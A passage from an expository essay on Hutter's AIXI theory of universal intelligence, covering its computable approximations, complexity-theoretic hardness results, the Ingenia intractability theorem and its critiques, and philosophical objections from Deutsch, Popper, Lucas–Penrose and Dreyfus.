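Hutter describes AIXItl as "effectively" more intelligent than any other agent with the same length and time limits. The qualifier matters because the theorem ranks agents by the estimates they can justify, so an agent that collects more reward can still rank lower. According to Hutter, this could happen if a program acts well without producing a good estimate, or if its estimates are sound but the proof is longer than P bits or does not exist. He also notes that the winning program may change from one cycle to the next, so each program has to continue a plan it did not start, like a chess player who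 takes over someone else's game.

### Does "optimal up to a constant" count as progress?

AIXItl improves Hutter's position in one way, because unlike AIXI it needs only a finite amount of computation, as Shannon's complete search of chess does. Hutter says that, roughly speaking, if a computable solution to the AI problem exists, AIXItl is one. He concedes that he seems to have moved the problem "just to a different level", but maintains that reducing AI to "(mere) computational questions" is a real result.

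The guarantee is most useful when the program stays the same while its inputs keep growing, as when multiplying ever larger tables, because the constant then becomes negligible. But an agent has only one lifetime, and if that is shorter than the preparation, the agent never acts. In AIXItl the factor of 2^ℓ also applies to every cycle, so it doesn't become negligible over time. Most of what AI researchers do is find the right program among 10³⁰ candidates, and AIXItl does this by trying all of them.

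Faster computers help little. Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need "very rapidly growing compute resources to achieve linear improvements in intelligence". They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each extra bit of program length doubles the computation AIXItl needs, so ten years of growth at this rate would let it search programs about 33 bits longer, about the length of four characters of text.

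AIXI's definition leaves out computing time, so a problem can count as easy for AIXI even when nobody can solve it. Hutter gives the example of messages encrypted with a key that is the product of two large primes. AIXI would need very little data to learn to read them, because the rule is short (find the two primes, then decode). But every known way of finding the primes is extremely slow. Hutter regards this separation of learning from computing time as a key insight of his theory, because it makes the definition so simple.

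Hutter himself raised the more worrying possibility that human reasoning is guided by information in our genes that resembles the binary digits of Ω, the total weight of all programs that stop. The first n digits of Ω would settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits, by the method described above for M(1). Evolution might have produced something like these digits through its enormous amount of computation. If so, nobody could derive an efficient agent from a short definition, because the definition would lack this essential information. Hutter gave no evidence that this has happened, but if it has, his claim that only computational problems remain would be true and of almost no use to anyone building an agent.

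### An approximation that learned to play games

Researchers have built smaller versions. Hutter mentions a descendant of Levin search, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (2004), which learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. The best-known approximation of AIXI itself is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and others published in 2011. Like AIXI, it mixes hypotheses and looks ahead, but it replaces both the hypotheses and the search with ones that a computer of the time could handle.

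The hypotheses are context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. The number of earlier bits used can differ between branches. Each branch counts the bits that have followed its context and forecasts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + ½)/(number of bits + 1). Suppose the agent has seen 0101010 and considers only two trees, one that uses no earlier bits and one that uses the previous bit. The first bit serves only as context, leaving six to predict. The tree that uses no earlier bits gives those six a probability of 5/1024, and the tree that uses the previous bit gives them 100/1024. If the two trees start with equal weights, the second now has 95 per cent of the weight. It gives a probability of 0.875 that the next bit is 1, and the weighted mixture of both trees gives 0.857.

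This is Solomonoff's method with trees in place of programs, and larger trees get smaller weights. It is faster with trees because they share branches. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits and about 210 billion that look back at most six, but an algorithm called context tree weighting can update the exact mixture of all 210 billion by changing only seven sets of numbers per bit. AIXItl has no comparable shortcut, because two programs that differ by one bit may have nothing in common.

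The agent plans by using the mixture to simulate possible futures, rather than searching the whole expectimax tree. In each simulation, it favours actions that have done well in earlier ones or that it has rarely tried. When time runs out, it takes the action with the best average result. This technique had recently been very successful in programs that play the board game Go.

Without being told the rules, the same agent learned by trial and error to play tic-tac-toe, a version of Pac-Man and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards. Hutter wrote that this was "finally muting earlier critique" that the theory was only a theory. The agent does show that mixing and planning can work together in more than one game, but it is only a weak test of the universal prior because it doesn't use that prior. Suppose a sign at the start of an episode shows which lever will give a reward, and the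 agent reaches the levers a thousand bits later. A short program can connect the sign to the lever, but a tree that looks back only a hundred bits can't. Hutter named long-term memory and better planning as the obvious extensions.

He also wrote that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. By 2015 DeepMind's DQN, a neural network rather than a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW, had learned 49 Atari games, training separately on each. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, concede that Universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

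### Moving the work from planning to prediction

Exhaustive planning takes a lot of computation even when the model is easy to compute. If an agent has 4 possible actions and 16 possible observations in each cycle, looking 10 cycles ahead means comparing 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, sequences of actions and observations. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids searching for the best action at every future step. It predicts its own future actions from its past behaviour, in the same way that it predicts everything else, and works out what each action available now would be worth if it went on behaving that way. It then takes the best action, which becomes part of the behaviour it learns from. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its performance converges to AIXI's.

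Self-AIXI still needs a universal predictor, so it is no more computable than AIXI. But according to Genewein and colleagues, it shows that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and large neural networks are good at prediction.

In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to imitate Solomonoff's predictor using no real data. They generated random programs, ran each one for a limited time, and trained the network on the outputs. A network with the lowest possible average log loss on these outputs would make the same forecasts as a universal prior that leaves out slow programs, without adding up the programs' weights. For example, if 89 per cent of the outputs beginning with 11111 continue with another 1, both would give another 1 a probability of 0.89 after 11111. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a 2026 extension by Aditya Cowsik and colleagues, in which the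 generator of programs evolves along with the network.

Neither method can cover every sequence. A network sees finitely many examples during training, and by the counting argument about functions that fit the data, these examples don't determine its forecasts for anything else. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the synthetic data can't fully explain why such networks do well on new inputs. The networks must have had a useful bias before training.

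### Do frontier models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that today's most capable AI systems roughly do. They reject the popular argument that neural networks work well because they can approximate any function, since a histogram can do that too. The question is which of the many functions that fit the data a network tends to compute.

In 2024 Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that an unexpectedly large share of a wide network's possible settings make it compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. If one picks settings at random until the network fits the data, the result is therefore likely to behave like a small network, and small networks can encode small circuits. Arthur Jacot (2026) found another possible mechanism by relating, for one common type of network, a measure of the settings' overall size to the size of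 the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Other researchers have argued that language models resemble Bayesian reasoners, or even Solomonoff's predictor, in how they pick up a pattern within a single text.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out gaps in this evidence. Narrow networks are related to short programs but are not the same. For example, a short program can repeat one instruction a million times, while a circuit without loops may need a separate part for each repetition. Adding a memory, or letting a model write out intermediate steps, brings it closer to a universal computer, but nobody has shown that such a model favours all short programs. It is also unclear whether practical training methods keep Jacot's measure small.

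Genewein and colleagues similarly say that training on internet text can be regarded as a limited form of universal compression that improves with scale, which gives some reason to expect current methods to go far. But they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and note that models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished model, because AIXI is a way of learning. One should compare it with a network's design and training method, or else give AIXI the same training data first. On a narrow set of tasks, the specialised network may well do better.

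Sterkenburg's objection to calling practical methods approximations of the universal prior also applies to the claim about frontier models, which has little content until someone names the universal machine and says how close the approximation is. When sequences come from random programs, researchers know which program produced each one and can compare the network's loss with that program's length, but they can't do this for human text because nobody knows what program produced it, if one did.

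## How hard each step is in feasible time

The proofs that Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are incomputable don't apply to anything an engineer can build, because any real system is computable. But AIXItl is computable too, and it would take far too long to choose even its first action. Computer scientists therefore study how hard finite problems are by how quickly the computation needed grows as a problem gets larger.

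An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³, where n is the size of its input. With n = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but needs 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether wedding guests can sit at ten tables so that no two enemies share a table. A computer can check a seating plan quickly, even when finding one takes a long time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem. This conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial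 amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and is probably larger.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A few hard kinds of guest list are enough to make the seating problem NP-hard, even if most real weddings are easy to seat.

### Learning a rule that is known to exist

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning that takes running time into account. A learner receives labelled examples, drawn at random from an unknown source, and must find a rule that will probably be right on nearly all new examples from the same source.

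The number of examples is rarely the obstacle. Suppose some program of at most 1000 bits gives the correct label every time. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs that short, and one that is wrong in more than 1 per cent of cases has a probability of at most 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of fitting 70,000 random examples. The probability that any such program fits them all is therefore less than 0.0001, so a program that short that fits all the examples is almost certainly right in at least 99 per cent of cases. The learner still has to find one, and trying all the programs is infeasible.

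Michael Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that no fast shortcut exists if certain ciphers are secure. These ciphers have a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key for decrypting it. Suppose a learner has to predict the last bit of a message from its encrypted form. It can make as many labelled examples as it likes by encrypting messages itself. Decryption with the secret key is a short, fast rule that fits them all. But if the learner found a rule that was right even slightly more often than a coin toss, it could use that rule to break the cipher. Kearns and Valiant extended this argument to logical formulas, a simple kind of neural network and finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states.

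Their result covers learners that must succeed on every source of examples. It is stronger than most worst-case results because a typical key is hard to break, not just a rare one. But someone still had to design the source to hide its rule. Many simpler rules are easy to learn. For example, if a label depends on whether certain features are all present, the learner can start with a list of every feature and cross out any that is missing from a positive example. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that finite automata also become easy to learn if the learner may choose inputs and ask for their labels, so acting can make learning faster as well as more dangerous.

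Hardness of this kind depends on more than P ≠ NP. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that an efficient form of universal induction is feasible if NP problems are easy on average. Public-key ciphers would then also be insecure, since breaking one means solving a typical case of an NP problem. Nobody has ruled out that NP problems are easy on average, even assuming P ≠ NP, because that assumption is only about the hardest cases.

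### Calculating a probability

Bayes's rule only multiplies and rescales probabilities, but there can be too many of them to list. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of values. Bayesian networks avoid listing them all by giving each variable's probabilities in terms of the few variables that influence it directly, as diseases influence symptoms in a medical network.

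A problem with a short description can still take a long time to compute. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that finding an exact probability in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. The seating problem shows why, since it can be turned into such a network. Each guest sits at a random table, and a chain of further variables checks the pairs of enemies one by one. The last variable is true if no pair shares a table. The probability that it is true is above zero exactly when a suitable seating plan exists.

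Approximate probabilities would be enough for most decisions, and simulation often provides them. A doctor's computer could estimate how common a symptom is by simulating thousands of patients and counting those who have it. But the doctor needs the probability of a disease given the symptoms, and if the combination of symptoms is rare, almost none of the simulated patients will have it. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate such a probability to within any fixed margin smaller than one half, so probably no fast method can guarantee that accuracy in every case. A program that always answered "one half" would already be within one half of the correct probability.

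Both results are again about the worst case. Exact calculation is fast if the network has no loops, meaning that at most one path connects any two variables. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that approximation is fast when no probability in the network is close to zero and there are few observations. The seating network doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because each of its checks succeeds with probability zero or one.

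### Planning when the agent can or can't see the state

With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, a planning tree ten steps deep has 10²⁰ leaves. A computer that checked a billion leaves a second would need about 3200 years.

Most of this work is unnecessary if the environment has few states and the agent always sees which one it is in. With 1000 states, many branches lead to the same state, and the best value from there on does not depend on how the agent arrived, so Bellman's equation needs only one value for each state and each number of steps remaining. If every action can lead to at most 10 next states, the calculation takes about 10 steps × 1000 states × 10 actions × 10 next states, or a million operations, instead of 10²⁰.

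When the state is hidden, the branches no longer merge, because each history may leave the planner with different probabilities over the possible states. For example, a robot that can't tell which of two identical corridors it is in has to plan with probabilities over its possible positions. The table shows how hard it is to find the best plan when every state and probability is given in advance.

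| | Limited number of steps | No final step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the state | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| The state is partly hidden | As hard as any problem in PSPACE | No program can always do it |

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the PSPACE result in 1987. They also showed that, under a standard assumption, an agent could not always choose its best action in polynomial time, even after unlimited preparation. The problem is easier if the agent receives no observations. Its plan is then a fixed list of actions, and a computer can quickly check how good the list is, so the problem is no harder than the hardest problems in NP.

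The last entry in the table comes from Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, who showed in 1999 that no program can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. The environment in their proof has finitely many states. Roughly, the agent's actions spell out a supposed run of a computer program, and the environment checks the run with random tests. A plan that is likely to succeed exists only if the program stops, so determining whether one exists would solve the halting problem. When the agent does not discount the future, no program can always find an approximate answer either. When the agent does discount it, nearly best plans remain computable, as they are for an agent that knows its environment.

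All these planning results are also about the worst case. "Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of states, so a polynomial-time algorithm can still take too long, because a machine with just 100 on/off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states. Chess players see the whole board, but Shannon's complete search is still infeasible because there are too many positions.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from human data is intractable. It disputes the widespread predictions that such systems will inevitably arrive soon.

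The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than real engineers do. Human cognition is assumed to be a form of computation. Ingenia can draw error-free examples at will, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

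Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) contains the ones that people might show in that situation. The fraction is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if n is 1000, the margin is 1/n², and 10 out of 1000 possible behaviours are human-like, a success rate of 1.0001 per cent is enough. Ingenia also needs only a small chance of finding such a program, as long as that chance shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

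Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that no method can solve AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, given standard assumptions about complexity. They prove it by showing that a fast learner would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, a source produces strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either a fast program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which.

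The proof uses the supposed learner as follows:

1. Give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with K set to k.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Suppose that, whenever a perfect program exists, the learner returns a program that is right 60 per cent of the time in one run out of ten. The chance that 50 runs all fail is then about half a per cent, and 1000 fresh examples are enough to tell a score of 60 per cent from a score of 50 per cent. This procedure is fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the learner cannot exist.

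Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to expose them. They draw the same conclusion about single capacities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because anyone who could quickly model and join the pieces would have a quick method for building the whole.

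Van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeat the conclusion for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. In the preprint, they write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI, although they allow in a footnote that AI systems may mimic people on narrowly defined tasks. They also rule out that machine learning will ever yield a tractable account of general capacities such as reasoning. In the published version, they claim only that there is no good reason to expect one.

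### Whose data does the proof use?

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses a broader kind of data than the one it set out to discuss. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the data as a record of what people do in various situations, but their proof allows data from any source that a fast program can sample. A learner might cope with everything people do and still fail on Hirahara's strings. Step 1 would then give the learner data it was never supposed to handle, and its failure would not contradict its ability to learn human behaviour.

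Guerzhoy tests the argument on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing situations and behaviours with photographs and labels leaves every step of the proof unchanged, so learning to classify the photographs should be intractable. But neural networks have learned to do this since 2012. The same argument would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

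If the learner has to cope with arbitrary data, the theorem holds, but Guerzhoy notes that it then has little to do with people. It was already well known that some rules are fast to apply but infeasible to learn, as Kearns and Valiant's ciphers illustrate. He compares the mistake to calling one logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are NP-hard in general. The seating problem, for example, is NP-hard with ten tables but easy with two. The two-table version can be solved by seating a guest at one table, putting all of that guest's enemies at the other, and continuing in the same way until everyone has a seat or two enemies end up together.

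The theorem's definition of success is another reason to think that human data are not the hard case. Suppose the situations are questions and the behaviours are all strings of 12 characters from an alphabet of 30, of which there are about 5 × 10¹⁷. Even if a million of these were human-like answers to each question, a random string would be one of them only about once in 500 billion tries. A program that always prints "I don't know" has learned nothing, but its answer is human-like whenever a person might say the same. If that is true of one question in a hundred, the program beats chance by almost a percentage point however long the questions are, which satisfies the formal condition. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar low to make their theorem stronger, and this works for arbitrary data, but it makes the task trivial for human conversation.

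The conclusion therefore depends on the first step, in which the proof treats an arbitrary source as human behaviour. The repeated runs and the tests on fresh examples are sound, but they provide no evidence about people.

### Can the proof be repaired?

Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, summarized the result more carefully in an earlier report on a talk by van Rooij. It said that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers always make such assumptions, so the theorem applies to their work only if it still holds under those assumptions.

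Guerzhoy doubts that a repair is possible, though he doesn't claim to have ruled one out. A repair would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", because nobody can prove a theorem about human behaviour without saying which data count as human. Guerzhoy says van Rooij presents the requirement that a fast program can sample the data as significant. That requirement falls far short of such a definition, because even sources that mostly produce gibberish can meet it.

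A defender could answer that people can carry out almost any procedure, so human behaviour must include some procedures that are infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for long procedures. Learning may become easy if the data include these written steps, and the problem may become artificial if they don't. Nobody can learn to predict messages encoded with a secret list of random digits, but this is not an interesting limit on AI. The defender would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important.

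A repair would also have to address inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no bias helps on every problem, but convolutional networks have one that suits photographs. To prove that learning human behaviour is infeasible, one would have to show that no bias suits it. Guerzhoy says that inductive bias is not directly at issue in the existing proof, which covers every learning method whatever its bias. It becomes a problem only if one tries to replace the proof's arbitrary data with human data.

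The 2026 article repeats the theorem without answering these objections, although the journal that published the theorem has since accepted Guerzhoy's paper too. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument about the burden of proof survives the objections. They say that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs a feasible procedure that is sure to find it. Nobody has shown that current methods are such a procedure, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no such proof. Whether a particular system behaves like a person has to be tested, and the theorem doesn't predict the results.

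Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that arguments of this kind may beg the question when they assume P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This dilemma doesn't follow if the claim of intractability is only about the worst case, since evolution had to solve only one case. But anyone who thinks that human cognition itself is the hard case has to explain how evolution produced it, perhaps by pointing to the enormous amount of computation that Hutter also considered.

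### Is the remaining work "only" computational?

Hardness results fall on the computational side of Hutter's distinction. This seems right for ciphers, because it is clear what counts as the correct message but finding it is hard.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that how much computation a task takes can also matter to conceptual questions. For example, some philosophers have suggested that a waterfall could count as playing chess, because with a suitable code one can match its movements to the moves of a good player. Aaronson replies that the code would be supplying the good moves. Whoever wrote it would already have to know them, and the waterfall would not help anyone find them faster. So whether something counts as playing chess depends partly on how much computation it takes to translate its movements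 into chess moves.

AIXI's formula ranks actions, so it has more content than the waterfall. But a similar doubt applies to calling AIXItl a solution to the AI problem, because nearly all of its computation is a search through programs, and the definition of AIXI does nothing to shorten that search.

The hardness results also affect what the right specification is. Every fast method described above depends on an assumption about the world, such as that a network has no loops, that the state is visible or that a rule has a simple form. An agent with limited time has to rely on some of these assumptions or others like them, and the universal prior doesn't select them, because it doesn't depend on how long programs run. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a similar use of complexity in cognitive science. If a theory implies that people solve an intractable problem, researchers have reason to revise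 its account of which problem people are solving. For example, a theory in which people calculate exact probabilities for any network would need such a revision.

Dagum and Luby's result means that, without further assumptions, no feasible agent can guarantee even a rough approximation of the ideal probabilities. So Hutter could not resolve the problem by replying that a real agent only has to come close to the ideal. Someone has to say which environments an agent should handle well and what counts as a good answer when time runs out. A faster computer would not settle those questions, because they are about what the right answer is.

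## Arguments that the whole task is impossible

Hutter remarked in 2009 that some people call the task impossible, but he did not name them. In 2012 he described such people as pessimists who reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) on religious, philosophical, mathematical or technical grounds. By AGI he meant a system that can solve a wide range of problems that people generally think require human-level intelligence. He wrote that "there are no convincing arguments against the feasibility of AGI" and that optimists had rebutted all the pessimists' arguments. But he conceded that the issue was unsettled, because the optimists had not built such a system.

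The claim that AIXI correctly defines what an intelligent agent should do is separate from the claim that people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, so a critic can refute one without refuting the other. If brains relied on a process that no computer can copy, the second claim might fail while AIXI's formula remained a good definition. By contrast, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is sure that machines can think and equally sure that Hutter's kind of theory does not describe how.

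### Popper and Deutsch on induction

Popper thought that nobody learns by induction. He held that a scientist guesses a theory, tests it, and drops it if it fails, and that passing a test does not make the theory more probable. If he is right, the first of Hutter's four steps, induction, mechanises a process that never happens, and prediction loses its basis too.

Deutsch illustrates this with the calendar. He had seen the year begin with 19 on thousands of days, yet he was not surprised when it began with 20. The LessWrong forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes this passage from his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", and several commenters reply that he has refuted only a very naive kind of induction. A learner that had seen only the years from 1990 to 1999 would have no reason to expect a 20, but one that had seen every year since 1900 could work out how the digits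 change and would expect 2000. In Solomonoff's terms, "add one to the year" is probably a shorter program than "add one to the last two digits and always put 19 in front". Another commenter objects that more data help only if the process behind them stays the same, which is the assumption Hume questioned.

Popper also had a mathematical argument, which he published with David Miller in 1983. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight and reports an even number. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split "it is a six" into two statements that together mean the same thing. One is "it is a six or it is even", which follows from the report. The other is "it is a six or it is odd", which they regard as the part that goes beyond the report, and its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. For any hypothesis h and evidence e, the probability of this second part changes by

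−(1 − p(h given e)) × (1 − p(e)),

which is never above zero. Deutsch, in an interview with Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, takes this to mean that evidence never supports the part of a theory that it does not logically imply. He adds that Popper and Miller wrote in such a condensed way that few people have taken the result on board, and that he and a colleague have spent several years trying to explain it better.

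The algebra is correct, but Deutsch's conclusion does not follow from it. "A six or an odd number" becomes less probable because the report has ruled out the odd numbers, which is no reason to doubt a six. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, ignoring all other programs, the probability that the sixth symbol will be 1 rises from 0.82 before any data to 0.89 after five 1s. The probability of Popper and Miller's second part, "the sixth symbol is 1 or the first five were not all 1s", falls from 0.91 to 0.89. Someone betting on the sixth symbol needs to know only the probability that it will be 1.

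Solomonoff's method is also closer to Popper's than the dispute suggests. It starts with all its programs, like guesses, rather than deriving them from the data, and it drops a deterministic program once that program makes a wrong prediction. The difference is that Solomonoff ranks the survivors. Popper needs some ranking too, because "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have survived the same tests. He preferred theories that are easy to falsify, but *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View*, a set of notes on algorithmic information theory, objects that falsifiability is "as subjective as simplicity". According to the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013), Hutter lists "Popper's denial of induction" among the approaches that his own outperforms. Hutter's claim seems right for an agent that has to bet, though the choice of universal machine is still arbitrary.

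### What Deutsch thinks is missing

Deutsch has a better argument, which does not depend on probabilities. He thinks that prediction is only a tiny part of thinking and that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people. A programmer who wants a program that explains dark matter can't specify it by listing the acceptable explanations, because she would have to discover them first.

One LessWrong commenter answers that a program could generate hypotheses at random and check each against the data. Another replies that nobody would go to a conference and propose a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. This exchange concerns the gap between a definition and a usable method, but Deutsch's example also raises a conceptual question. Shannon could define a win at chess without knowing the winning moves, but nobody has an equally clear test for a good explanation.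 Agreement with the data isn't enough, because a table of all the measurements agrees with them perfectly and explains nothing. Solomonoff's prior gives such a table little weight because it is long, but the theory doesn't establish whether the shortest program that reproduces the measurements would explain dark matter.

Deutsch also argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because to predict a discovery in detail is to make it. In 1900 a forecaster of energy supplies had no way to include nuclear power. Even if someone had told her about it, she might have wrongly predicted that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air, because she could not have foreseen the movement that later opposed nuclear power. In theory, AIXI escapes this argument because it runs every program, including any that simulate physicists, so it could make their discoveries itself. A real agent is much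 smaller than the world and can't do that, so Deutsch's point seems correct for real agents.

Deutsch still writes that AGI "must be possible", in the abridged version of his essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He argues from the universality of computation, which means that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as one likes, including a brain. He also thinks researchers may be only one idea away, since the relevant information has to fit into the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. A LessWrong commenter doubts this, because chimpanzees might already have three of four necessary ingredients, and the fourth would not be enough by itself. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, lists the claim that AGI is "inevitable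 but very hard".

Hutter says that only computational problems remain, but Deutsch calls the development of AGI "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". He says that trying to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. He proposes conjecture and criticism instead, but he doesn't say how a program should criticise a conjecture, and he admits that clearing away the old misconceptions would not provide the answer.

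### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. If such a system is consistent and can express basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that it can't prove. Roughly, the statement is "This system does not prove this statement." The philosopher John Lucas argued from this in 1961 that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994.

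1. If a mathematician's mind were a computer, some formal system would prove exactly what she can come to know in mathematics.
2. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel statement.
3. She can see that the statement is true.
4. So her mind is not that computer, and the same reasoning applies to any other.

The trouble is in the third premise. She can prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, she has to know that the system is consistent, and she could hardly know this by looking at a system large enough to describe everything she could ever prove. Gottlob Frege, a great logician, did not notice that his own axioms were inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it in 1902. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "This formula cannot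 be consistently asserted by Lucas". Everyone except Lucas can see that the sentence is true, but nobody would conclude from this that Lucas has no mind.

Hutter replies that Lucas and Penrose treat the mind as an infallible deductive machine, which neither humans nor computers have to be. Deduction is not among his four steps. An agent that learns from experience can come to trust arithmetic as most mathematicians do, because people have long used it without finding a contradiction, though the agent can turn out to be wrong.

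Penrose also suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. If he were right, some environments would lie outside AIXI's hypotheses, which would weaken AIXI's induction and prediction even if the argument from Gödel fails. Like Hutter, Legg (2008) answers in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter, that standard physics contains no law that computers cannot simulate. If physicists ever found one, a computable approximation would still be very accurate across a huge range of situations, and one could probably rebuild the theory on a stronger model of computation. Deutsch agrees that exotic physics is an implausible source of human abilities.

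Gödel's theorem does restrict designers. Legg proved that, beyond a certain complexity, nobody can prove that a particular program is a very general predictor. But engineers rarely prove that a system will be competent before they build it. They train it and then test it, and Gödel's theorems don't prevent that.

### Dreyfus and the frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original frame problem, which arises for robots that reason in logic. A programmer who tells such a robot that painting a box changes its colour must also tell it that painting the box does not move it, open the door or switch off the light. With 100 actions and 1000 facts, this may take up to 100,000 statements. Logicians later found compact ways to state that nothing changes unless there is a reason for it.

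Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which Daniel Dennett illustrated in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of consequences to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

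The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a related argument since the 1960s, most fully in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Acting sensibly requires noticing what matters in a situation. A rule for what matters would apply only in some situations, so it would need another rule for when to use it, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, skills and concerns make some things stand out, while computers can't avoid it because they have only facts and rules. If this is right, a machine fails before induction begins because it has no way to select which observations to learn from. It fails again at the decision step because it has no way to select which consequences to consider.

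AIXI doesn't have this difficulty because it considers everything. It calculates even the consequences for the walls, finds that they make no difference to the reward, and is no worse off for having checked. It therefore doesn't need to be given a way of picking out what is relevant beforehand. A real agent can't check everything, so it has to ignore most things before it knows how they would have affected the result. Dreyfus's argument therefore doesn't undermine Hutter's definition, but it seriously challenges the idea that the remaining work is routine.

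Dreyfus's argument is weaker against machines in general, because its last premise describes only one way of programming them. Hutter himself says that early AI relied on the wrong paradigm, deductive logic. Neural networks learn from examples which features to respond to, rather than working from facts and rules that a programmer wrote down. Dreyfus acknowledged this when he reissued his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their sense of which things are alike.

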